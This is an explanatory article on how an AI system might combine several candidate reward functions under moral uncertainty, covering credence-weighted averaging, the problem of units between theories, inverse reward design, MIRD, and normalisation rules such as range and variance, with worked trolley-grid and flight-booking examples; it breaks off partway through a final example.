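# How an AI system can combine uncertain reward functions: normalisation, irrelevant alternatives and menu-dependence

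## Background: a system that does not know which reward function is right

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, the system tries to maximise the total of those numbers. Designers usually give the system one reward function and assume it is correct, but they often cannot guarantee that it is. They may have several candidates, any of which might be correct, and the system has to act before anyone settles which one is. Philosophers call the same problem moral uncertainty when a person who partly believes each of several moral theories has to decide what to do.

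Such a system needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the candidate reward functions and their probabilities into a choice. Most of the difficulties in designing these rules appear even in an example small enough to work by hand.

### A trolley on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) rebuilds the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy, as a small grid of squares. A runaway trolley moves right at every time step towards X people on the track, where X ranged from 1 to 10 in training. The agent, a figure that the learning system controls, can move up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns on to a side track and hits one bystander. Otherwise the trolley hits the X people.

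The menu is the set of options available in a given decision. Here the options are to switch or do nothing, though variants of the grid add a third. The agent actually picks one of four moves at each step, so "switch" is shorthand for any run of moves that ends on the right square in time. A policy is a rule that specifies what the system does in every situation it may meet, so a policy for this grid covers every position of agent and trolley and every value of X.

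The first of the two candidate reward functions, called *all-harm* here, subtracts one for each person the trolley hits. The second, *caused-harm*, subtracts one if the trolley hits the bystander, which happens only because the agent stepped in, and nothing for people the agent fails to save. Ecoffet and Lehman label them utilitarianism and deontology, as rough stand-ins for two large families of moral theory.

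| Candidate | Switch (one person hit) | Do nothing (X people hit) |
|---|---|---|
| All-harm | −1 | −X |
| Caused-harm | −1 | 0 |

The return is the sum of the rewards from the start of an episode to its end. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Ecoffet and Lehman leave it out because these episodes are so short, so the return is the number in the table. When the outcome is uncertain, the system uses the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that X is 5 and the switch jams one time in five. Under all-harm, trying to switch has an expected return of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.8, which is much better than the −5 for doing nothing. Under caused-harm, trying to switch has an expected return of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8, so doing nothing, at 0, is still better.

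With a working switch, the best policy under all-harm is to switch whenever X is more than 1, and the best policy under caused-harm is never to switch. The system's credence in a candidate is the probability it gives to that candidate being correct. Credences sum to one, so the system might have a credence of 0.6 in all-harm and 0.4 in caused-harm. Ecoffet and Lehman fix the credences in advance and suggest that they might come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders.

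### Where the candidates come from

Rival reward functions can arise because people say one thing and do another. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, a user who says she wants the healthy avocado toast but almost always eats the cake. A method that learns from language will infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from behaviour will infer that she prefers cake. Alice may only have wanted to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and keep failing.

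In their other example, an assistant must book Alice one of four flights: $1 and nine hours, $2 and five hours, $6 and two hours, or $9 and one hour. She has asked for the shortest flight, so one candidate reward function subtracts 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings lean towards cheap flights, so the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The first function scores the flights −82, −47, −24 and −18, and so ranks the one-hour flight highest. The second scores them −18, −23, −56 and −82, and so ranks the nine-hour flight highest.

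Evidence may not settle which reward function is right. The standard way to pool two sources is Bayes' rule. For each reward function, it multiplies how likely each source's evidence would be if that function were the true one. When the sources conflict because one method rests on a bad assumption, each reward function makes the evidence from one source or the other very unlikely, so every product is tiny. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the assistant should then spread its belief widely, including over the trade-offs between those the two sources suggest, and ask Alice before it books.

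The training of language models produces rival reward functions even without a conflict of this kind. Developers commonly use human judgements about which of two answers is better to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. They attribute the variation partly to the randomness of training and the modest size of preference datasets, which typically contain hundreds of thousands of pairs.

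A spread in reward models' raw scores is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the usual statistical model of comparisons uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. Ten reward models could therefore give the Superman answer ten different scores and still rank the answers in the same order.

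Rankings do not have that problem, but they also differ between reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. The orderings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. Some of this variation seems to come from the language model on which developers build the reward model. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words to do with agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words to do with communion. The difference persisted when the preference data and the fine-tuning were identical. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which had three reward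 models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts, points instead to differences in training data and annotators. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a developer who uses an existing reward model is choosing one candidate among several.

Moral theories are the remaining source, and the one with the longest literature. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a trend towards treating moral good and evil as further goals for a reward function to express. This leaves open which moral theory the function should express. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that hardly anyone is entitled to near-certainty on contested questions, because ethics is difficult, equally careful people disagree, and people are overconfident in general (those who say they are 98% sure of something are wrong about 30% of the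 time). They call the numbers a moral theory gives to options a choiceworthiness function, which can be treated here as a reward function. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, observe that even a single individual typically takes up several moral perspectives.

### Uncertainty about outcomes, and disagreement between people

The jammed switch was a case of uncertainty about outcomes, which better information would remove. An agent that knows the switch works and that X is 5 knows what will happen, but its credences in the reward functions can still be 0.6 and 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of £20, which could buy either a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. Someone may know all of this and still not know whether she is obliged to give the money away.

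The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in where the numbers come from. When the switch may jam, a single reward function scores both possible outcomes, so −1 and −5 come from the same row of the table and share a unit, whereas uncertainty about which reward function is correct involves a separate row for each candidate.

Some philosophers hold that this second kind of doubt makes no difference to what an agent ought to do. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls externalism, an agent ought to follow the true moral principles, whatever it believes about them. The entry also gives the natural reply that the true principles are hard to discover and people must decide somehow. For someone designing a system, this reply seems decisive, because nobody can carry out the instruction "use the correct reward function".

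Disagreement between people is a different problem from uncertainty about which reward function is right, but the formulas are the same, with people in place of candidate reward functions and shares of the population in place of credences. MacAskill and colleagues make extensive use of this, borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) addresses disagreement between people. It fits a set of eight reward models so that their split between two answers matches the split in human votes. The weights in that set describe a population rather than degrees of belief, and there is no further fact about which of the eight is right.

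Pooling everyone's preferences into a single reward model loses information about how people disagree. The model's scores cannot distinguish a population that is evenly split between two answers from one in which nobody much cares. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) claims that such a model cannot even distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That is too strong for a single pair of answers, because unanimity drives the two scores apart and an even split pulls them together.

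A rule that ignores a person's preferences can also be unfair to that person, but, as MacAskill and colleagues note, one cannot be unfair to a theory. If a system with credence 0.1 in caused-harm never acts on it, the worry is that caused-harm may be true, not that its losing is unjust to anyone. A rule that gives every candidate reward function an equal say therefore needs a different defence from the one for giving citizens equal votes. People can also misstate their preferences to get their way, which a reward function written down in the system cannot do.

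The survey that Ecoffet and Lehman suggest would blur this distinction. If 40% of respondents favour caused-harm, treating 0.4 as the probability that caused-harm is correct is a further step that needs justification.

### What the numbers in a reward function mean

The standard account of such numbers goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and it starts from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. It supposes a value of 100 for a complete cure, 90 for a partial cure and −100 for the patient's death. The 90 means something quite definite. It means that a certain partial cure is exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of a complete cure and a 5% chance of death, because 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 90. (For a skin complaint this is an alarming doctor, which is a good reason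 to translate such numbers into gambles before trusting them.)

The same reasoning can be used to construct the scale. We can assign the worst outcome any number and the best outcome any higher number. Every other outcome's number is then the expected value of the gamble between worst and best that is exactly as good. The partial cure must be 0.95 if death is 0 and a complete cure is 1, or 90 if death is −100 and a complete cure is 100. Only the two starting numbers are free, and choosing them amounts to choosing a zero point and a unit.

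If a reward function *u* represents a set of preferences between gambles, then so does *k·u + c*, for any constant *c* and any positive *k*. The expected value of *k·u + c* is *k* times the expected value of *u*, plus *c*, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. By the theorem, no other transformation preserves the ranking of all gambles. The theorem applies to preferences that meet four conditions: any two gambles are comparable, the preferences do not run in circles, small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference, and mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it.

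*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states the result for gambles over an agent's whole history. The version in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) makes explicit that, in reinforcement learning, this freedom applies to the return, which is the total reward along a course of events. The rewards for single steps can vary even more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that reward can also be moved between steps within an episode, provided that the additions change every return by the same amount. On the trolley grid, for example, a designer could give the agent a point for stepping on to the switch and take it back when the agent steps off or the episode ends, without changing any return.

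Some moral theories do not meet the four conditions. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, without giving any meaning to *how much* worse. Such a theory fixes only an order, so its numbers are even less constrained. Ecoffet and Lehman consider only candidates that meet the conditions, but the free choice of unit is enough to cause problems even for these. For example, we can set X = 5 again and multiply each candidate by ten.

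| Reward function | Switch | Do nothing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-harm | −1 | −5 | Switch |
| All-harm × 10 | −10 | −50 | Switch |
| Caused-harm | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Caused-harm × 10 | −10 | 0 | Do nothing |

Multiplying a reward function by ten also leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged. Under all-harm, hitting one person for certain is as bad as a one-in-five chance of hitting five, since −1 = 0.2 × (−5). The two are still equally bad after the multiplication, since −10 = 0.2 × (−50). With the switch that jams, caused-harm gave −0.8 for the attempt and 0 for doing nothing. It now gives −8 and 0, so doing nothing still ranks higher.

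The −1 under "switch" means different things in the two rows of the original table. In all-harm, it counts one person harmed. In caused-harm, it marks the breach of a rule against doing harm, and −10 or −1,000 would have expressed the same preferences over every gamble on this grid. Those preferences therefore cannot show which number is the right one to compare with the −1 in all-harm. A system with a single reward function never needs to know this, but a system that must weigh one candidate against another does, and it cannot work it out from each candidate's preferences taken separately.

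## Averaging over candidate reward functions and the problem of units

The simplest way to combine candidate reward functions is to average them, weighting each by its credence. This requires a credence for each candidate and a common unit for their scores. Researchers have developed detailed methods for finding the credences, but choosing the unit has proved harder. On the trolley grid, changing the unit alone can reverse the agent's choice.

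### Treating a written reward function as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function only on dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Her function doesn't assign lava a sensible value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

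The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function the better it makes the robot behave in the test environment, judged by her true standards. A reward function here is a list of weights on features of the terrain, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let *w* be the true weights, and let *φ* be the average feature counts when the robot follows the written function in the test environment. The probability that the designer writes that function is proportional to exp(*β* × *w·φ*), where *w·φ* is the true value of the robot's behaviour and *β* measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every possible *w*.

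The test environment contains no lava, so the count for lava is zero whatever the robot does there, and the true weight on lava does not affect the calculation. A severe penalty for lava is therefore as probable after the engineer has written her function as it was before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with a planner that avoids risk, and in their grid world the robot drove around the lava. In another version, two sensors whose readings had always matched during testing gave different readings for some squares, one indicating grass and the other the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

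The exact calculation takes a lot of computing, because it involves working out how the robot would behave under every other reward function the engineer might have written. One shortcut is to imagine that she demonstrated the behaviour *β* times. The robot then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from these imagined demonstrations.

### Two sources that conflict

When two sources conflict, Bayes' rule gives every reward function a tiny product, and rescaling the products to sum to one can make the result look confident. Krasheninnikov and colleagues include a simple version of this method among their baselines. It assumes that each source reports the true weights plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. The result is a bell curve centred midway between the sources, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 for each weight, however far apart the sources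 are.

Alice's four flights show how this can go wrong. The sources' weights on dollars and hours were (−1, −9) and (−9, −1), so the bell curve centres on (−5, −5). A reward function drawn from it ranks the $2, five-hour flight first about 92% of the time. The one-hour and nine-hour flights, which the sources recommend, come first in fewer than one draw in 100,000. The assistant is nearly sure of a compromise for which it has no evidence. Units already matter here. Dividing all the weights by ten leaves both sources' preferences unchanged but makes the noise large relative to the weights, so about a quarter of the draws put a positive value on spending money.

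Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties that a better distribution should have for an assistant that must act now, ask questions and keep its options open. If each source gets a few weights wrong at random, the true weights probably match one source in some places and the other source in the rest, so the distribution should include every such mixture. In the flight example, this adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) to the original two. The distribution should also include trade-offs between those of the two sources, so that the assistant has a reason to ask questions. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the probability should go to reward functions that also lead to it. For example, a household robot should not have to ask whether to use soap on the dishes if both sources lead it to do so. Finally, the behaviours that the two sources lead to should be about equally likely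 under the distribution.

Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), goes through behaviour instead of averaging weights. It draws one reward function in three steps:

1. Draw a number *b* between 0 and 1. The experiments used a distribution that favours values near the two ends.
2. Simulate a set of runs through the environment. Each run has probability *b* of coming from an agent that pursues the first source's reward function, and otherwise comes from an agent that pursues the second's. Both agents choose well but not perfectly.
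3. Treat the whole set as one person's demonstrations, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward function that best explains them.

Repeating these steps produces a distribution over reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that every reward function in it leads to behaviour whose average feature counts are a mixture of the two sources' counts. An agent that follows any of them therefore does no worse, as measured by the true reward function, than one that follows the worse of the two sources. A variant, MIRD-IF, draws the runs in step 2 from all the mixtures of the two sources' weights instead of only from the two originals.

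The table compares both versions with five simpler baselines. "Strong" agreement means the distribution respects the sources feature by feature. "Medium" agreement requires this only when the sources lead to identical behaviour, and "weak" agreement requires it only when every mixture of their weights also leads to that behaviour.

| Method | Includes mixed weights | Includes trade-offs in between | Respects agreement | Balanced |
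|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | No | No | Medium | No |
| Bell curve around the midpoint | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted averages of the two | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of all mixtures | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| All mixtures, equally likely | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

The first two columns record only whether a reward function has some probability, however small, so the bell curve passes both even though it did poorly on the flights.

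Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all seven methods in a small grid kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, and every step is irreversible. The planner's objective included a penalty for actions that made it harder to satisfy reward functions in the distribution. In one test, one source gave cake a weight of 3, the other gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. With MIRD the agent made dough, which rules out pasta, while with MIRD-IF it left the flour alone. Making dough is the better choice if at least one source is right about which food is best. If both are wrong, pasta may be best, and the agent needs the flour to make it. No method can satisfy both the requirement for mixed weights and the strong requirement for agreement, and the choice between MIRD and MIRD-IF depends on how much the designer trusts the sources.

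In a second test, two sources both favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. Every method except the bell curve led the system to make a cake. The bell curve had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a probability of about 22% that cake was bad.

In the test most relevant to units, one source gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight that varied from 0.01 to 0.7. Since either source might be right, the agent should have made dough and stopped. Adding the two reward functions always led to toast, because toast had the larger weight. Agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF made toast least often, although they sometimes did nothing, because the third step can give dough a negative weight. The methods' advantage over adding makes sense, since multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the method needs a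 fully known environment, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that even one draw could take too much computation to be practical in a realistic one. An agent that maximises expected reward over MIRD's distribution also still needs a common unit, because it adds scores from different reward functions.

### Credences that vary with the situation

These methods attach one probability to each reward function. Szabo and Modgil propose that credences in moral theories should vary with the situation, and even with the option being considered. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room holds scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient, and the robot has time to save only one. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the insulin because it may save many diabetics, and 0.4 in a rule to help anyone in immediate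 danger.

The robot is too small and has too little time to forecast the blockade well, so its utilitarian score for the insulin room is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism for that room by 0.1, which lowers it from 0.6 to 0.06. The credence in the rule is 0.4, so after rescaling, utilitarianism gets 0.13 and the rule gets 0.87. The outcome in the patient's room is clear, so the credences there stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

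Using different credences for different options can make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks below another. In another version of the case, one form of utilitarianism scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and a second form scores them at 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin higher. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, the insulin averages 2.2 and the patient 2.61, so the robot goes to the patient. This breaks the Pareto condition, which forbids choosing an option when every candidate ranks another available option higher. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled, and argue that the result is not necessarily a fault.

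A simpler diagnosis is that the adjustment treats uncertainty about outcomes as uncertainty about which theory is correct. A poor forecast is uncertainty about outcomes, like the switch that jams, and the robot can account for it in the utilitarian score by averaging over the ways the blockade might go. The probability that utilitarianism is correct does not depend on which room the robot is thinking about. The adjustment makes more sense if credences are the shares of people who would want the robot to use each theory, which is how Szabo and Modgil mostly treat them. But the weighted average is then no longer an expected value, and it loses the justification for using one.

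### Maximising expected reward

With credences in hand, the averaging rule is short. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the credences, and *W*₁(*a*), *W*₂(*a*) and so on are the scores that the candidates give to option *a*, then

expected reward of *a* = *C*₁ × *W*₁(*a*) + *C*₂ × *W*₂(*a*) + …

and the system chooses the option for which this sum is largest. Philosophers call the rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, and Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, treats it as the standard example of a rule for combining moral theories. It is also convenient in reinforcement learning. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a designer can add up the credence-weighted rewards at each step and train an ordinary agent on the result.

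The main argument for the rule is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty. When the switch might jam, the agent weighted the badness of each outcome by its probability, and MacAskill and colleagues argue for treating moral uncertainty the same way. They imagine someone who is 51% confident that it is right to harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. On that view, doing nothing is slightly wrong, while on the other view, doing the harm is gravely wrong. Acting on the more probable view would mean accepting a 49% risk of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% risk of a slight one.

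Following the most probable theory also makes the answer depend on how finely we divide the theories. Utilitarianism at 60% beats a rival at 40%, but if we split utilitarianism into two versions at 30% each, the rival wins, even when the two versions agree completely about the case. Averaging avoids this problem because 0.6 × *W* = 0.3 × *W* + 0.3 × *W*.

Averaging can also pick an option that no candidate ranks first. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a strength. In their example, Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat much the same behaviour as a weakness. They construct a case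 in which the options that two reward functions rank highest share a certain feature, but the option with the highest total reward lacks it.

The two verdicts are consistent if the scores are more trustworthy in one case than in the other. Each of Susan's theories is supposed to score every option correctly if it is true. With a designed reward function, a hedge depends on the function's scores for options it would never select. Those scores may mean very little, because the designer usually checks only the behaviour the function produces, as in inverse reward design.

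The rule also needs scores. As Tarsney notes, one cannot multiply a position in a ranking by a probability, so the rule does not apply to theories that only rank options.

### How the unit changes the choice

Suppose the trolley grid has five people on the track, and let *p* be the agent's credence in all-harm. Switching scores −1 under both candidates, so its expected reward is −1. Doing nothing scores −5 under all-harm and 0 under caused-harm, so its expected reward is −5*p*. The agent switches when *p* is above 0.2.

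If we multiply caused-harm by ten, as before, switching has an expected reward of −*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and doing nothing still has −5*p*, so the agent switches only when *p* is above 10/14, or about 0.71. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in all-harm switches with the original caused-harm function but does nothing with the multiplied one. In general, if *k* is the penalty that caused-harm gives to switching, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + *X* − 1).

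| People on the track | Threshold with a penalty of 1 | Threshold with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Ecoffet and Lehman made the same comparison with trained agents. They gave switching a penalty of 1 in one version of caused-harm and 10 in a "boosted" version, and trained for 10 million time steps. They then ran one episode for every combination of 300 credences and 300 values of *X*. The boost strongly changed the range of cases in which the agent switched. When they first scaled both candidates to equal variance, the boost made no difference. Each plot comes from a single training run, which would normally be weak evidence, but here the algebra already predicts the effect.

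### Tiny credences in theories with huge numbers

A factor of ten is small compared with the differences that can arise between moral theories. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* illustrates this with three ways of valuing a population. Average utilitarianism uses the average welfare per person, and total utilitarianism uses the sum. "Exponential utilitarianism", a theory invented for illustration, multiplies the average by two to the power of the population size. The table shows the value each theory gives to three possible populations with made-up welfare levels.

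| Population | Average | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person at welfare 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 people at welfare 1 | 1 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 people at welfare 0.05 | 0.05 | 500 | about 10³⁰⁰⁹ |

Someone with a credence of 0.98 in average utilitarianism and 0.02 in total utilitarianism gets an expected value of 10 for the first population and about 21 for the second, so the theory with 2% of the credence determines the ranking. If the same person adds a credence of one in 10¹⁰⁰ in exponential utilitarianism, the third population has the highest expected value, by a factor with thousands of digits.

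Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an example with a less artificial theory. A person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining one-in-a-million credence to a near-absolute ban on lying, which allows a lie only if it would do as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Weighted by that credence, each lie is still as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so the person should not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

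One could accept this. Some theories may have higher stakes than others, and letting the stakes decide can't be unfair to a theory. Expected value works the same way under ordinary uncertainty, where a one-in-a-million chance of a prize outweighs any fixed sum if the prize is large enough. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about lying should probably be suspicious of expected value in ordinary cases too.

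There is a different reply to exponential utilitarianism, because the size of its scores depends on the unit chosen. Dividing them all by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves the theory's preferences unchanged and reduces the third population's score to 0.05. A credence of one in 10¹⁰⁰ in the theory then has a negligible effect on the average. The theory dominates only if one point on its scale is worth as much as one point of average or total welfare, and nobody has given a reason to think so.

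The ban on lying is harder to dismiss in this way. Both theories in that case value saving lives, and it seems natural to suppose that they value it equally and differ only over lying. The ban's enormous numbers follow from that supposition. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond with the principle of equal say, which calls for scales that give theories equal influence when they have equal credence. They argue that a person who is nearly sure of one theory should not generally end up doing things that are very bad according to it.

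### Matching candidates on a shared case

In the lying example, the value of a life served as an anchor, a case on which both theories agree and from which we can work out the rest of the scale. Average and total utilitarianism appear to offer an even better anchor, because the average and the total are the same number in a world with one person. We could let the two theories agree there.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice that would quadruple the population and halve average welfare. This would double total welfare, so total utilitarianism favours it and average utilitarianism opposes it. Suppose there are 8 billion people at an average welfare of *w*. If the two theories are scaled to agree for a population of one, the total rises by 8 billion × *w* and the average falls by *w*/2. A credence in total utilitarianism of about one in 16 billion is then enough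 for the weighted average to favour the change.

The two theories can just as well agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, which requires multiplying the average by 10¹⁰⁰. The loss then becomes 5 × 10⁹⁹ × *w*, and average utilitarianism blocks the change unless the credence in it is below about one in 6 × 10⁸⁹. Matching the theories at the present population is far more moderate, since the change is then approved when the credence in total utilitarianism is above one third. But neither theory singles out the present population, and the scale would change with every birth and death.

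Everyday resources can also serve as anchors. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed scaling every theory so that an extra dollar has the same value under each. Most decisions change the present situation only slightly, as an extra dollar does, whereas a scale set by the best and worst possibilities gives weight to remote ones. A theory under which money has almost no value would need an enormous multiplier, so Christiano suggested replacing the dollar with a small slice of everything the agent owns. The post's author objected that two very similar theories could still receive very different weights.

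Christiano later found a more serious problem, a sign error. The original reasoning assumed that a theory's weight falls as it gains resources, but the weight rises. Suppose that two theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and share a budget of $100 equally. Under each theory, value is the logarithm of the money spent on its aims, so an extra dollar is worth one divided by the amount already spent. Weighting the theories so that an extra dollar counts equally for each makes a theory's weight proportional to its current spending. The weights start out equal, and maximising the weighted sum moves the budget to $60 and $40. Those amounts become the new weights, and the next rounds give $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, until the less probable theory has nothing. Christiano concluded that the approach still seemed reasonable for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

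### Whether the comparisons have a true answer

The anchors give such different results that one may wonder whether a correct comparison exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list several philosophers who think that comparisons between moral theories are never, or almost never, possible. John Broome, for example, holds that different theories value a change in population in different units, which may not be comparable. Ecoffet and Lehman likewise think that no fact settles whether, in their grid, caused-harm should give switching a penalty of 1 or 10.

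MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case about pleasure and self-realisation, two goods that an earlier philosopher had offered as obviously incomparable. Rebecca thinks each is equally likely to be what makes a life good. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure self-realisation, or a life with almost the maximum of both, lacking only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Nearly everyone would advise her to choose the third, which seems to require some comparison between the two goods.

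But it requires only a very loose comparison. If each pure life scores 1,000 on its own good and 0 on the other, and the combined life scores 999 on both, then the combined life has the highest expected value at any exchange rate between 1/999 and 999. The case rules out only extreme rates, since the highest rate it allows is about a million times the lowest. On the trolley grid, a far smaller range of rates was enough to reverse the decision.

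Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, defends an intermediate position. Theories that share enough principles can often be compared precisely, and the lack of a comparison between very different theories is no reason to give up hedging in general. For instance, two versions of all-harm that differed only over whether to count animals could share the unit that both use for people. This does not help us compare all-harm with caused-harm unless someone can show that a harmed person counts equally in both.

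Dividing theories into smaller claims does not avoid the issue either. Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent spread its credence over specific hypotheses about value instead of whole theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that comparisons between such hypotheses need just as much justification, though it offers a way to put Carr's method into practice.

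Ecoffet and Lehman mention a more practical option, inferring the scale from what people think an uncertain agent should do. If experts judged that an agent with equal credence in both candidates should switch only when more than five people are on the track, the threshold formula would give a penalty of 4 for switching. The agent could then use that penalty at other credences and other values of *X*. Because the penalty is derived from the experts' judgement, it could not be used to justify that judgement. If experts disagreed, their judgements would imply different penalties.

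A designer can choose a scale without settling the dispute, because a scale can serve any of three aims that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish. It can be a claim about how the theories really compare. It can deliberately depart from the real comparison, for example to keep theories with very high stakes from dominating every decision, as a society might limit the influence of a person with extremely strong preferences. Or it can be a workable convention for theories that have no real comparison.

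If the scale is meant to reflect how all-harm and caused-harm really compare, at most one of the two penalties in the boosted experiment can be right, and the designer might be able to work out which by reasoning about harm. If the scale is a convention, reasoning about harm can't settle the matter, and the designer needs some other standard for choosing a scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equal say as that standard, and also for deliberate departures from the real comparison. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

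## Normalisation rules and what each holds equal

A normalisation rule sets each candidate's scale by dividing its scores *W*(*a*) by a statistic *s* of those scores, such as the gap between its best and worst options. This makes the statistic the same for every candidate. The system then averages the rescaled scores, weighted by credence. Multiplying a candidate's scores by ten also multiplies its *s* by ten, so the rescaled scores stay the same. That is why the boosted penalty made no difference once Ecoffet and Lehman had scaled both candidates to equal variance.

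*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares six rules, which differ only in how they compute *s*. In the table, *n* is the number of options, *m* is the candidate's mean score, and "abs" means ignoring the sign of a difference.

| Rule | The divisor *s* |
|---|---|
| Range | max *W* − min *W* |
| Max-mean | max *W* − *m* |
| Mean-min | *m* − min *W* |
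| Variance | the standard deviation, √(sum of (*W*(*a*) − *m*)² / *n*) |
| Mean absolute difference | average of abs(*W*(*a*) − *W*(*b*)) over all pairs of different options |
| Median deviation | sum of abs(*W*(*a*) − median) / *n* |

If a candidate gives every option the same score, *s* is zero under all six rules. The rules then leave its scores unchanged, which is harmless because equal scores cannot affect the choice.

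The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories in 2000, under the name "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". Economists call the same procedure the zero-one rule. Max-mean and mean-min were first raised as objections to it. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen argued that giving everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1 is no fairer than giving the worst option 0 and making the total over all options equal 1. Once the worst option is at 0, the total is the mean times the number of options, so when that number is fixed, Sen's alternative is mean-min. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), Sepielli called Lockhart's choice arbitrary and asked why one should not instead equalise the gap between the mean and the maximum, or the mean difference between options. Neither Sen nor Sepielli recommended these alternatives. Cotton-Barratt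 and colleagues added variance and median deviation, and they developed mean absolute difference into a rule and gave an argument for it.

### One example under all six rules

Suppose there are five options and two theories. The two-level theory permits A, B and C, forbids D and E, and makes no finer distinctions. The outlier theory rates three options the same, one much lower and one much higher.

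| Option | Two-level theory | Outlier theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 10 |

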